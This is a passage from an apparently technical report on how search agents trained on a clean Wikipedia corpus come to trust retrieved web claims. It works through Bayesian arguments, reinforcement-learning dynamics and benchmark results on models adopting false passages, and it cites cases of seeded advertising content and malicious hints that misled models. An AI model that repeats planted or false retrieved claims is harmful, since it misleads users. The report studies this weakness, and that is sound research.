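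This is lower than the 3.3% that Semnani and colleagues found for Wikipedia, but it does not show that the web is more consistent. Xu and colleagues compared each claim only with the pages cited in the same overview, typically eight. Google had selected those pages, and a page that disagreed with the rest might never have been cited. Xu and colleagues also left out social media and video sites.

Agreement between pages can also mislead, because several pages may contain the same copied mistake, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each page is right about such claims 80% of the time. If three pages independently give the same answer, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If two of them were copied from the third, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one page.

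Tang and colleagues traced a case in which this affected an answer. They asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank brands of road bike, and in two of three runs its answer included a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client of the network. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The phrase also appeared in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts on Bilibili, one of the three platforms. An agent that counted those accounts as separate sources would find strong support for a ranking that came from one advertising campaign.

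Common ownership makes such repetition easier. He and Govindan found 18 machine-generated sites, with over 290,000 posts between them, that collected advertising money through a single account. Each site attributed all its articles to one invented author. Among sites with an identifiable advertising or affiliate account, 17.3% of the machine-generated ones shared it with another site, compared with 8.8% of the rest. He and Govindan did not check whether sites with the same owner repeat the same errors. Sites that use the same language model might also repeat the same errors, even if they have different owners, but these audits did not test that either.

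Passages in Wiki-18 are not fully independent, since editors can copy from one article to another. Copying does less harm there than on the open web because the copied statement is usually right.

### What search engines get right

A search agent reads the pages a search engine returns, not a random sample of the web. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) summarises earlier audits of ordinary search engines, which found that low-credibility news sources were relatively rare in the results. Higher-ranked results also tend to be more credible. Xu and colleagues combined expert and public ratings to score the credibility of domains from 0 to 1. The first link on Google's results page averaged 0.78, the top three 0.75 and the full page 0.62. An agent that reads only the top few results, as Search-R1 read only the top few passages, therefore avoids some of the weaker sources.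 However, the ratings covered just under half of the links, and half of all first-page links led to social media, video and forum sites, which do little editorial checking.

Ordinary search results look even better for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's top five results for 3,610 questions. About 26% of the pages they could read came from the US National Institutes of Health, the Cleveland Clinic and the Mayo Clinic. AI Overviews drew somewhat less on the two clinics and somewhat more on commercial publishers such as WebMD.

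Live search also returns a good deal of Wikipedia. It was the most-cited domain in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, and *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes another audit of five systems and 11,000 real queries that found the same. An agent that moves from Wiki-18 to the web will still read some text of the kind it trained on.

The web's largest advantage is that it is current. Wiki-18 cannot contain the name of an ambassador appointed after December 2018. Dai and colleagues worry about misinformation, but they also point out that local corpora are often outdated or incomplete. Web search engines also let an agent restrict a query to certain sites or recent pages, while the retrievers used with frozen corpora usually have no such filters.

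The one large gap in the audits is that they do not measure what share of the relevant claims in search results are false. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews, but this measures how faithfully Google's model summarised its sources, not whether the sources were accurate.

Web pages offer clues about their reliability. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on whether they named a qualified author, gave references, showed a date and disclosed funding or advertising. They had to collect each page's full visible text, because the usual software for extracting an article removes most bylines, review notes and "last updated" labels. An agent that receives only the extracted article may therefore miss cues that a human visitor would see.

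| | Frozen corpus (Wiki-18) | Live search results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly accurate | Varies by site and topic, with no overall measurement |
| Agreement | Contradictions are uncommon | Pages conflict, and some agree only because they share an origin |
| Date | 20 December 2018 | Anything from years old to minutes old |
| Motive of the author | Mainly to inform, under a neutrality rule | To inform, sell, persuade or earn advertising money |
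| Visible source cues | Article title only | Web address, often with an author and date, unless extraction removes them |

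## What default trust is and when it is miscalibrated

Default trust is how readily an agent accepts a relevant retrieved claim when nothing marks the source as good or bad. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often sources of that kind are right, so a sentence from an encyclopedia article deserves more belief than the same sentence from a promotional page. "Trust" here refers only to what an agent does with a claim.

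Default trust is a disposition, so an experimenter has to measure it by showing the agent many claims and counting how often it accepts them. Passages in Wiki-18 don't indicate their quality, so an agent that trains on them relies on default trust every time it accepts a claim.

### Why the definition rests on behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define a person's trust in a machine as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. Other factors, such as a lack of time, can prevent trust from leading to reliance.

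Asking a language model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and companies. They measured how far each model's answer moved when they attached a source to each fact, then asked the model directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the preference its behaviour showed. Someone who wants to predict how an agent will treat web pages should therefore measure how it responds to them.

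Search-R1 allows four actions per episode, so an agent that has already searched three times must answer or fail. If it accepts the last passage without checking, the reason may be this limit rather than trust in the passage.

### The standard for two candidate answers

Bayes' rule shows how much an agent should believe a page that contradicts its memory. Suppose the agent's memory favours answer X and is right with probability *p*. A retrieved page gives answer Y, and the page's source is right with probability *r*. If X and Y are the only candidates, and the source's errors are independent of the memory's, the probability that Y is correct is

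$$P(Y) = \frac{r(1-p)}{r(1-p) + (1-r)p}.$$

The term *r*(1 − *p*) is the chance that the source is right and the memory is wrong, and (1 − *r*)*p* is the chance of the reverse. Since the source and the memory disagree, these are the only possibilities.

Suppose the agent recalls that a singer was born in Houston, with *p* = 0.7, and retrieves a page that gives McComb. If the source is right 97% of the time (*r* = 0.97), the probability of McComb is 0.291 / (0.291 + 0.021), or about 0.93. If the source is right 60% of the time, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. The agent should therefore accept the claim only from the more reliable source. With two candidates, the rule reduces to accepting the page when *r* is greater than *p*.

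Most questions have more than two possible answers, but the odds of McComb against Houston stay the same if the memory's remaining 0.3 and the source's errors are both spread evenly over the alternatives. Independence matters more than the number of answers, because if McComb were a common mistake that many pages repeat, the page would deserve less belief than the formula gives it.

An agent can also decline to answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Under this scoring, the best policy is to give the most likely answer if its probability is above 0.5 and to abstain otherwise. In the example, the agent should answer McComb when its probability is 0.93 and Houston when its probability is 0.61. If a wrong answer scored −3, the threshold would rise to 0.75 and the agent should abstain instead of answering Houston.

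Pham Van and Tran also prove that no fixed way of settling such conflicts is best for every collection of text. An agent that always follows the page has an expected score of 2*r* − 1, while one that always follows a memory with *p* = 0.7 scores 0.4 regardless of the pages. Following the page is therefore better where 97% of pages are right, with a score of 0.94, and worse where 60% are right, with a score of 0.2. So the same agent can be well calibrated for one collection and miscalibrated for another.

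Pham Van and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, methods that relied on the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when those facts were correct and −57 to −74 when the decisive fact was false.

### Wrong level and insensitivity to the source

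An agent's trust is miscalibrated if its average level is too high or too low for the sources the agent meets, or if it does not vary with their reliability. Lee and See call the match in level "calibration" and the ability to distinguish levels of reliability "resolution". In this report, calibrated trust requires both.

An agent can have the right average level of trust and still do badly. Suppose half of its pages come from a source that is right 97% of the time and half from one that is right 60% of the time. An agent that cannot tell the sources apart should treat every page as 78.5% reliable, the correct average. If its memory is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7), it accepts every page that contradicts its memory and is right in 61% of those disagreements. An agent that accepted the better source and rejected the worse one would be right in 74% of them.

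An agent can also rank the two sources correctly but trust both too much. If it treats them as 99% and 80% reliable, both figures exceed 0.7, so it too would accept everything. This agent only needs to lower its overall level of trust, while the other has to learn to distinguish its sources.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found both faults in two small models, Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters and Gemma 4 E2B. They asked four-option questions with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy and compared the answers with and without the hint. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of an answer's probability divided by the probability that it is wrong. For a predictor whose errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, Bayes' rule gives a shift of

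$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The justified shift towards the hinted answer is zero at 25% accuracy, where the predictor is only guessing, and negative below that. Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the hinted answer even at 25% and 0%, so they trusted the predictor too much. Their trust also varied too little with the stated accuracy. Between 5% and 95%, the shift should have grown by 5.89 units, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

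Guo and colleagues also attributed hints to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. The average shift was still about +0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50% to 61%. When the hint was in a mock retrieved passage, an explicit warning not to trust the contents weakened the hint's effect but did not remove it. These models are tiny by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

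Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person needs a reason to believe what someone tells them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists think the hearer may believe the speaker unless there is a reason for doubt, called a defeater. Critics of non-reductionism object that this would let someone believe a random blogger.

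Default trust applies to claims with no visible reason for or against them, which is the case reductionists and non-reductionists dispute. High default trust is therefore not irrational by definition. Whether it is too high depends on how reliable unmarked sources are in the agent's surroundings. Reductionists also disagree among themselves, in a way that resembles the difference between level and sensitivity. Global reductionists ask whether testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists ask whether this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Both reductionists and non-reductionists agree that a hearer should stop believing a claim when an unanswered defeater appears, so on either view an agent that follows a source after a credible warning is making a mistake.

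### Four things that resemble default trust

**Faithfulness** is whether an answer matches the retrieved text. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce, and Pham Van and Tran point out that the answer was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread. It would have passed a test of faithfulness. An agent can also report a text faithfully without accepting it, for example by answering "a forum post recommends glue, probably as a joke". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term "situated faithfulness" for what a user wants, a correct answer whether or not the retrieved text is correct.

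**Filtering for relevance** means ignoring passages unrelated to the question. Huang and colleagues note that such methods do not handle passages that are relevant but contradict what the model knows. An agent that skips an article on the wrong singer may still believe a false birthplace in an article on the right one. We therefore learn little about an agent's default trust by testing it with unrelated passages, even if it ignores all of them.

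**Readiness to search** comes before an agent retrieves any text. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and found that it searched on every question. When they told it to answer from memory alone, it got 27.6% of the questions right, so more than a quarter did not need a search. They score decisions about whether to search with an F1 measure that treats "search not needed" as the category to detect. Search-R1 scored 0 because it never skipped a search.

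That score does not depend on what the agent does with the results. An agent could search every time and still reject most of what it finds. Lin and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter agents to first decide whether to search. These agents did 34% to 38% less unnecessary searching than Search-R1, but their accuracy was about two points lower. Such an agent reads fewer false pages and so may give fewer false answers, even if it believes each page just as readily.

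**Deference to the user**, or sycophancy, is a tendency to agree with the person asking. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attributed claims either to the user or to a document. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. In the Llama family, the base (only pre-trained) models relied more on users on average, while the post-trained versions relied more on documents.

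It is unclear how separate the two tendencies are. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user and another source endorsed different wrong answers, and models that changed their answer mostly sided with whichever one the prompt presented as more trustworthy. A user's false claim also had about the same effect when only a private grader would read the answer. These results suggest that a model treats the user largely as one more source. But *BASIL* (2025) reports that a user's belief shifted models' probability estimates more than a third party's did. Until this is settled, a test of default trust should put the false claim in the retrieved text and use a question that expresses no opinion.

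### Adoption, override and abstention

The adoption rate is how often a false claim shown to the agent ends up in its answer. It is the most direct measure, but an agent can score a perfect zero by ignoring everything it retrieves. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) raise this objection to tests that contain only false text, and their benchmark also includes cases where the page is right and the model's memory is wrong. Huang and colleagues similarly test each question once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one.

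Adoption also depends on how much the model knows. A false page cannot help an agent find the right answer, so an agent given false pages is at most about as accurate as it would be from memory. Two agents with the same default trust will get different results if one knows more.

The override rate deals with part of this problem by counting adoption only on questions the model answers correctly without searching, so every adoption replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In tests by Wu and colleagues in 2024, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 61% of such cases and Claude Opus in 31%. Llama 3 adopted it in 53% but gave a third answer in another 26%. Their formal definition counts any wrong answer, so it would put Llama 3 at 79% by including cases where the model was confused rather than trusting the retrieved text.

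Even a clean override rate depends on both how strongly the model initially favours the true answer and how far the passage shifts it towards the false one. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, point out that a model abandons a true answer only when the shift exceeds its initial preference. Suppose a false passage shifts the log-odds by 2 units. It overturns an answer held at 80% (log-odds of 1.39) but not one held at 90% (2.20). A model with stronger initial preferences for true answers will therefore have a lower override rate, even if each passage shifts it just as far. De Marez and colleagues studied user pressure and other social cues in 56 models, but the arithmetic is the same for retrieved text. This matters when comparing a search agent with the model it was trained from, because training may change how strongly the model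 favours true answers as well as how it responds to passages.

Testers will also find more overrides if they use subtle errors rather than absurd ones. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of a drug, which it recalled as 20 mg. When they changed the page to give 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model still answered 20 mg.

Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to the false text. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without a user's challenge to the model's answer. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers without being challenged. Huang and Zhang therefore subtract the rate of changed answers in a matched control from the rate when the user challenges the model. For a search agent, the equivalent control would be the same question with a passage that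 omits the false claim. It also helps to ask the question several times without search, since a single right answer may have been a lucky guess.

Abstention is the share of cases in which the agent declines to answer. It can indicate sensible doubt about a page, but an agent that always abstains is useless, and abstention can make the override rate misleadingly low. Pham Van and Tran looked at 267 cases in which Llama 3.1 knew the answer but was given false facts. With an ordinary prompt, it gave a wrong answer in only 20% of them, but the false facts usually stopped it from giving the answer it knew. It answered correctly in just 12% and abstained in the remaining two-thirds or so.

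### Hard cases

A well-calibrated agent can reject a true claim from an unreliable site. Suppose the page that correctly gives McComb belongs to a site that is right 60% of the time, and the agent's memory favours Houston at 0.7. The agent should still answer Houston, even though it is wrong in this case, because the same policy is right in 61% of such disagreements. If the agent can see that the site is unreliable, the case tests only whether its trust varies with the source, not its default trust.

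*A false claim on a reputable page.* An agent that adopts a rare error from a source that is right 97% of the time has also followed the better policy. This complicates many experiments, because researchers often make false pages by editing good ones. Wu and colleagues changed numbers and names in text from Wikipedia, the Associated Press and UpToDate, a medical reference site for clinicians. The edited passages look reliable but are wrong every time, and the agent has no way to detect this. A high adoption rate on such passages shows that the agent would accept a well-written falsehood. It does not show that the agent trusts reputable pages too much, which depends on how often those pages are wrong in practice. GRACE avoids this problem by letting a tester mix true and false versions in any proportion. Huang and colleagues also use real Reddit posts that contain factual mistakes, so part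 of their test has errors in the kind of text where people make them.

An agent that reads a false page may still give the right answer from memory. It may have weighed the page and rejected it, or it may ignore pages in general. Telling which requires looking at how it responds to true pages as well. Li and colleagues call a model "selective" if it keeps its right answers against false claims and gives up its wrong answers for true claims, each at least half the time. Most of their 27 models were "impressionable" instead. On average, the models accepted 78% to 90% of correct claims that contradicted a wrong answer, but kept only 31% to 41% of their right answers when a claim was false.

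Whether an agent recalls the right answer also depends on the procedure around the model. Pham Van and Tran's study gave a Qwen model wrong facts on questions it could answer alone, and it answered 8% of them correctly. When it first had to write notes on what it knew about those facts, it answered 67% correctly. Default trust is thus a property of the whole agent, including its prompt and the order of its steps, so a measurement of the bare model may not apply to the agent.

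When the model knows nothing about a question, its memory favours neither of two candidates, so *p* is 0.5 and the formula gives P(Y) = *r*. Accepting the page is then reasonable if its source is right more often than wrong, so a model that almost always adopts the page's answer is not necessarily at fault. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that had to rely on a store of notes from other agents. The models abstained in all 1,551 cases where the store had supplied nothing. When it held one false note and no true one, they repeated the false note in 97% to 99% of cases. When it held both a true note and a false one, they gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases.

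The override rate excludes such questions, although they are the main reason to give a model a search tool. Adoption alone also does not distinguish a calibrated agent from a credulous one on these questions, since both will accept a single plausible page from a fairly good source. They differ in how confidently they state the claim, whether they look for a second source, and whether they abstain when the only available source is usually wrong.

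## The argument that clean training rewards accepting what is retrieved

An agent that accepts nearly every relevant claim is well calibrated when the pages it reads are nearly always right. According to the clean-training argument, reinforcement learning over a Wikipedia corpus produces such an agent, which then treats other web pages the same way. The argument has five premises, some much better supported than others.

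| | Premise | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | During training, a relevant retrieved claim nearly always matches the gold answer | Inferred from the construction of the datasets and partly measured |
| 2 | The reward therefore favours accepting a claim over checking it | Derived from a simple model, with related measurements in older systems |
| 3 | Training never reinforces doubt that never pays | Derived from the algorithm and measured in tiny models on a puzzle |
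| 4 | Without source cues in the passages, the agent cannot learn to trust selectively | Derived from the format of the corpus |
| 5 | The habit carries over to other sources | Assumed |

### Premise 1: retrieved claims match the gold answer

A retrieved claim is relevant if it offers an answer to the question. Let *r* be the share of relevant claims that match the gold answer. During training, the gold answer stands in for the truth because the score depends only on matching it. *r* is likely to be high in all four main question sets because their gold answers come from Wikipedia or agree with it.

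*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) draws its questions from real Google queries of eight words or more that had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator read each question beside that page and marked a short answer on it, if there was one. The gold answer is therefore what a Wikipedia page states, whether or not it is true. Annotators also rejected questions that were ambiguous, asked for an opinion or depended on a clearly false assumption, which removes many questions on which sources would disagree.

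In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both. One pair covers the rock band Mother Love Bone, whose singer died days before the planned release of its first album, and an album by the singer's earlier band, Malfunkshun. The question asks for the name of that earlier band. An agent that finds the same paragraphs in Wiki-18 will find the gold answer in them, unless an editor has since changed it.

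2WikiMultiHopQA uses a second source, Wikidata, a collaborative database of structured facts. Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated questions from templates and Wikidata entries. They required the Wikidata value to also appear in the matching Wikipedia article, which would normally have excluded any fact on which the two sources disagreed. They also discarded questions with more than one true answer.

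Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* by chaining together simple questions from five earlier datasets based on English Wikipedia, including Natural Questions, and reusing their answers. They removed questions whose answer was missing from the accompanying paragraph, and questions for which none of five trained models gave an answer that even partly overlapped with the recorded one. The second filter was meant to catch annotation errors, but it would also remove questions whose paragraphs point to a different answer. Search-R1 used MuSiQue only for testing, though Zhao and colleagues included it in their training questions.

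One objection is that the labels are less reliable than this suggests. When four experts reviewed a sample of short answers in Natural Questions, they found no convincing evidence for 16% of them and called another 33% correct but debatable. An agent could read an accurate passage, answer correctly and still score 0. Contradictions within Wikipedia lower *r* further. Semnani and colleagues found that other text in the dump contradicted 4.0% of AmbigQA answers.

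Wrong labels do little to encourage doubt, however. If the annotator marked the wrong name, an agent that rejects the accurate passage is unlikely to reach the same wrong name another way. Doubting a passage increases reward only if the passage disagrees with the gold answer and the agent has some other way to reach that answer. Labelling mistakes rarely meet both conditions, though a contradiction between two articles can. Missing documents are a separate problem because they reduce how often the agent sees a relevant claim. A value of *r* around 0.97 is therefore plausible for the questions that matter here, but it is an estimate, and the four dataset papers do not report the figure.

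### Premise 2: the reward favours accepting over checking

Suppose the agent has retrieved a claim that answers the question. It can accept the claim and repeat it, or it can check the claim first, reject it if something looks wrong, and then answer from memory. Three quantities determine how well checking works:

- *f* is the rate of false alarms, the share of matching claims that the agent wrongly rejects.
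- *d* is the rate of detection, the share of non-matching claims that it rejects.
- *m* is the accuracy of its memory.

With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, accepting earns *r* on average. Checking earns

$$r(1-f) + rfm + (1-r)dm.$$

The first term covers matching claims that pass the check. The second covers matching claims that the agent wrongly rejects but replaces with the same answer from memory, and the third covers bad claims that it catches and corrects. Subtracting *r* shows that checking is better only when (1 − *r*)*dm* is greater than *rf*(1 − *m*), which gives a break-even point:

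$$r < \frac{dm}{dm + f(1-m)}.$$

With the illustrative values *f* = 0.1, *d* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.3, which were not measured on any agent, checking earns more reward than accepting only when *r* is below 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. At *r* = 0.97, accepting earns 0.97 and checking about 0.91, because rejecting good claims loses far more reward than catching the few bad ones gains. At *r* = 0.6, accepting earns 0.60 and checking 0.63. With the same detection rate and memory, checking would earn more at *r* = 0.97 only if the agent rejected fewer than about 1 in 125 good claims.

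The value of *m* is, if anything, too high for these models. Jin and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 13% of Natural Questions and 18% of HotpotQA correctly when answering directly without searching. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised these figures to 30% and 24%. At *m* = 0.15, the break-even point falls to about 0.51.

The derivation depends heavily on what the agent does after it rejects a claim. A search agent can search again instead of relying on memory. If the second search produced the gold answer 80% of the time, replacing *m* with 0.8 in the formula would put the break-even point at 0.96. At *r* = 0.97, accepting would then earn 0.97 and checking 0.965, so the reward would hardly discourage checking.

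The result also changes for questions the model knows well. With *m* = 0.9 the break-even point is 0.98, so checking yields more reward than accepting even in a corpus where 97% of claims match. The override rate counts these questions, on which training rewards accepting least and may even favour checking.

One reply is that a second search uses one of Search-R1's four actions and may return another passage from the same encyclopedia that disagrees with the first, with no sign of which to believe. The other is that questions that small models know well are a minority, and probably an even smaller one in R1-Searcher's training set, which Song and colleagues filled mostly with questions that an untrained model seldom got right even with retrieval. The premise is therefore reasonable for most of training but does not hold for every question.

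#### Evidence from supervised readers

Earlier experiments tested something close to this premise in "readers", models that answer from passages a retriever has already chosen. These readers learned by imitating gold answers, not through reinforcement learning. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained readers on Natural Questions with one passage per question. For questions a reader answered correctly, they then replaced the answer in the passage with another name or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They measured the memorisation ratio, which is the share of original answers among all replies that gave either the original or the substitute.

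Longpre and colleagues varied retrieval quality during training by using lower-ranked passages. The more often the training passages contained the gold answer, the less the reader later relied on memory. They conclude that with a perfect retriever "the reader learns to trust the passage".

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a reader that can read up to 100 passages. They used Wiki-18, the same corpus as Search-R1. The table shows results for readers that received one altered passage at test time.

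| Passages per question in training | Questions with the answer in those passages | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% |

The number of passages rises along with the share that contain the answer, so this table alone cannot separate their effects. Longpre and colleagues kept the number at one and found the same tendency, which makes the presence of the answer the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues also found that the reader with 100 passages took its answer from them 83% of the time even when none of them contained the gold answer.

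Both experiments varied whether the answer was present, not whether the text was true. In a further experiment, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set and treated the substituted answer as the gold answer, so that a reader was rewarded for repeating a falsehood. The memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers also occurred in training. These readers learned to follow the passage because it agreed with the label. Training on a corpus full of errors would produce the same habit if the gold answers contained the same errors.

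#### What multi-hop questions teach

Multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, do reward an agent for rejecting passages. In the Mother Love Bone example, one paragraph also mentions Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam. An agent that answers "Pearl Jam" scores 0, so it has a reason to check that it has the right musician. MuSiQue makes this check harder by adding distracting paragraphs that closely resemble the useful ones.

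The distracting statements in multi-hop training are true but concern the wrong person or thing, so an agent can reject them by judging relevance alone. The habit of comparing passages could still help it notice a false claim, so this training may teach some checking as a by-product. Jin and colleagues found that their agent made more searches per question as training went on, but that does not imply that it doubted the results more.

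### Premise 3: training never reinforces doubt that never pays

Under exact match, an agent that answers "the sources conflict" or "I don't know" scores 0, the same as for a wrong answer. Repeating a claim with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than expressing doubt. This follows from the scoring rule, so it holds for any corpus, however unreliable.

When a retrieved passage disagrees with the gold answer, an agent can earn reward by doubting the passage and answering differently. GRPO can reinforce that doubt only if at least one attempt at the question rejects the passage and succeeds while other attempts fail.

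#### An experiment with keys and hammers

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a text puzzle in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. An agent has to leave a room, but obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer opens the chest. A failed key produces the message "nothing" in both worlds, so the agent has to judge whether it was unlucky or the rule has changed.

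If a rule changes with probability ν, an ideal agent's belief that it has changed after *k* failures is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

If a rule changes 5% of the time, the probability π that it has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one try left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so switching to the hammer is better once π is above about 0.44.

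Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. The player in those games switched tools with exactly the probability π(*k*), which gave the models a known starting habit. They then trained the models further with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. The table gives the share of probability the models placed on the hammer.

| Situation | Ideal belief | Before reinforcement learning | After | Better bet |
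|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% rule, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% rule, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% rule, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning made the models choose the key more often when it was the better bet and less often when it wasn't, even though the key wins most games. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible policy.

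The result changed when the starting model rarely tried the hammer. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made switching to the hammer after two failures rarer in the training games, while keeping it the better choice. When the games included a switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4 or 16 attempts. At 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Instead, training kept rewarding the key, which cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

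Between these extremes, 53 of 210 runs learned to switch for all nine test rules, 138 for none and only 19 for some. The outcome was predictable before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 10 such groups, the chance of learning was 10%; with 35 it was 50%, and with 80 it was 90%. This explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget, since the same number of attempts makes fewer groups. The expected number also predicted that more training could teach a rare action. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions.

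The count worked better than two alternatives in all thirteen training set-ups that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried, although the number of groups needed varied. The models had at most 85 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the larger Search-R1 agent, and played a puzzle with a vocabulary of 108 words. The researchers did not test PPO, the algorithm that produced the main Search-R1 results. They also tried a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, but did not get as far as reinforcement learning because it could not play whole games reliably.

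#### How far the analogy goes

Applying these results to search agents relies on an analogy in which using the key corresponds to accepting a passage and reaching for the hammer corresponds to rejecting it. But the player can see that a key has failed before the game ends, while the agent may get no sign that a passage is false before the final score.

The threshold of 35 groups also comes from the puzzle, but a rough calculation shows what it would mean if it did transfer. A Search-R1 run has 500 steps with a batch of 512, which makes 51,200 groups of five if the batch counts attempts. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) counts 169,615 questions in the two training sets, so the run would not need to repeat any. If 3% of the groups met a wrong but relevant claim, doubt could be rewarded in about 1,500 of them. An untrained model that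 rejected such claims and recovered in 1% of attempts would produce about 75 successful groups, well above the threshold, while a rate of 0.1% would produce about 8, well below it.

So it is probably too strong to say that doubt leading to a different answer is never rewarded. It may succeed dozens of times in a search agent's training run. But the same agent would also doubt some of the accurate passages in the other 97% of groups, where doubt usually loses it the reward. In the closest parallel, the first row of the table, switching after one failure would have won about a fifth of the time, and training still halved the rate of switching. Training discourages doubt that is rewarded less often than acceptance, unless the agent can recognise the cases that call for doubt.

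Pre-training may already have given the model some scepticism, which a short training run could leave intact. In that same row, the probability of switching fell only to 10%. Groups with equal scores change the model very little, so a sceptical habit that seldom affects the answer could survive. Chen and colleagues also found that a reader trained to copy still used its memory. On one subset of Natural Questions, they replaced the answer in half of the passages that contained it. The reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%, although equal numbers of passages supported each.

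That result makes a complete loss of scepticism unlikely, but it depends on having good passages beside the bad ones. When Chen and colleagues altered all the passages, the share of original answers fell to 2%. Scepticism can also survive training only if the model had some to begin with. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested, none of which had been trained as search agents, easily gave up right answers when shown a false claim. If the starting model already accepts almost everything, clean training has little scepticism to remove and so has little effect on trust.

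### Premise 4: without source cues, trust cannot become selective

Wiki-18 passages come from one publisher and show no source cue beyond a title. If good and bad claims look alike, the agent has to apply the same rule to both. At *r* = 0.97 and with the illustrative numbers above, the best rule is to accept every claim.

This part of the argument is a derivation, and it covers only what the agent can learn about sources. The agent can still see other signs of error, such as a claim that conflicts with a confident memory or with a second passage. An article's title also helps somewhat. In the contradiction over Lúcio Costa's age, an agent could reasonably prefer Costa's own article to a remark in the article on Oscar Niemeyer. If such preferences earned reward often enough, training could reinforce them.

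Preferences learned on Wikipedia would not prepare the agent for the differences between pages on the web. For example, preferring the article about the person in question does not help it choose between a manufacturer's page and an independent test, since both may have the product's name in the title.

The premise also allows that a model may already prefer some sources to others before this training. Schuster and colleagues found that attaching sources to conflicting facts shifted models' answers without any training on a search task. Training on Wiki-18 neither gives an agent practice in using such preferences nor directly rewards it for abandoning them. The premise therefore supports the claim that this training cannot teach selective trust, but it does not show that a trained agent lacks it.

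### Premise 5: the habit carries over to other sources

An agent trained only on Wikipedia could learn to accept whatever the search tool returns, or to accept only text that reads like an encyclopedia. Both rules earn the same reward on Wiki-18, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. An agent that learned the narrower rule would treat a forum post or an advertisement as the model did before this training.

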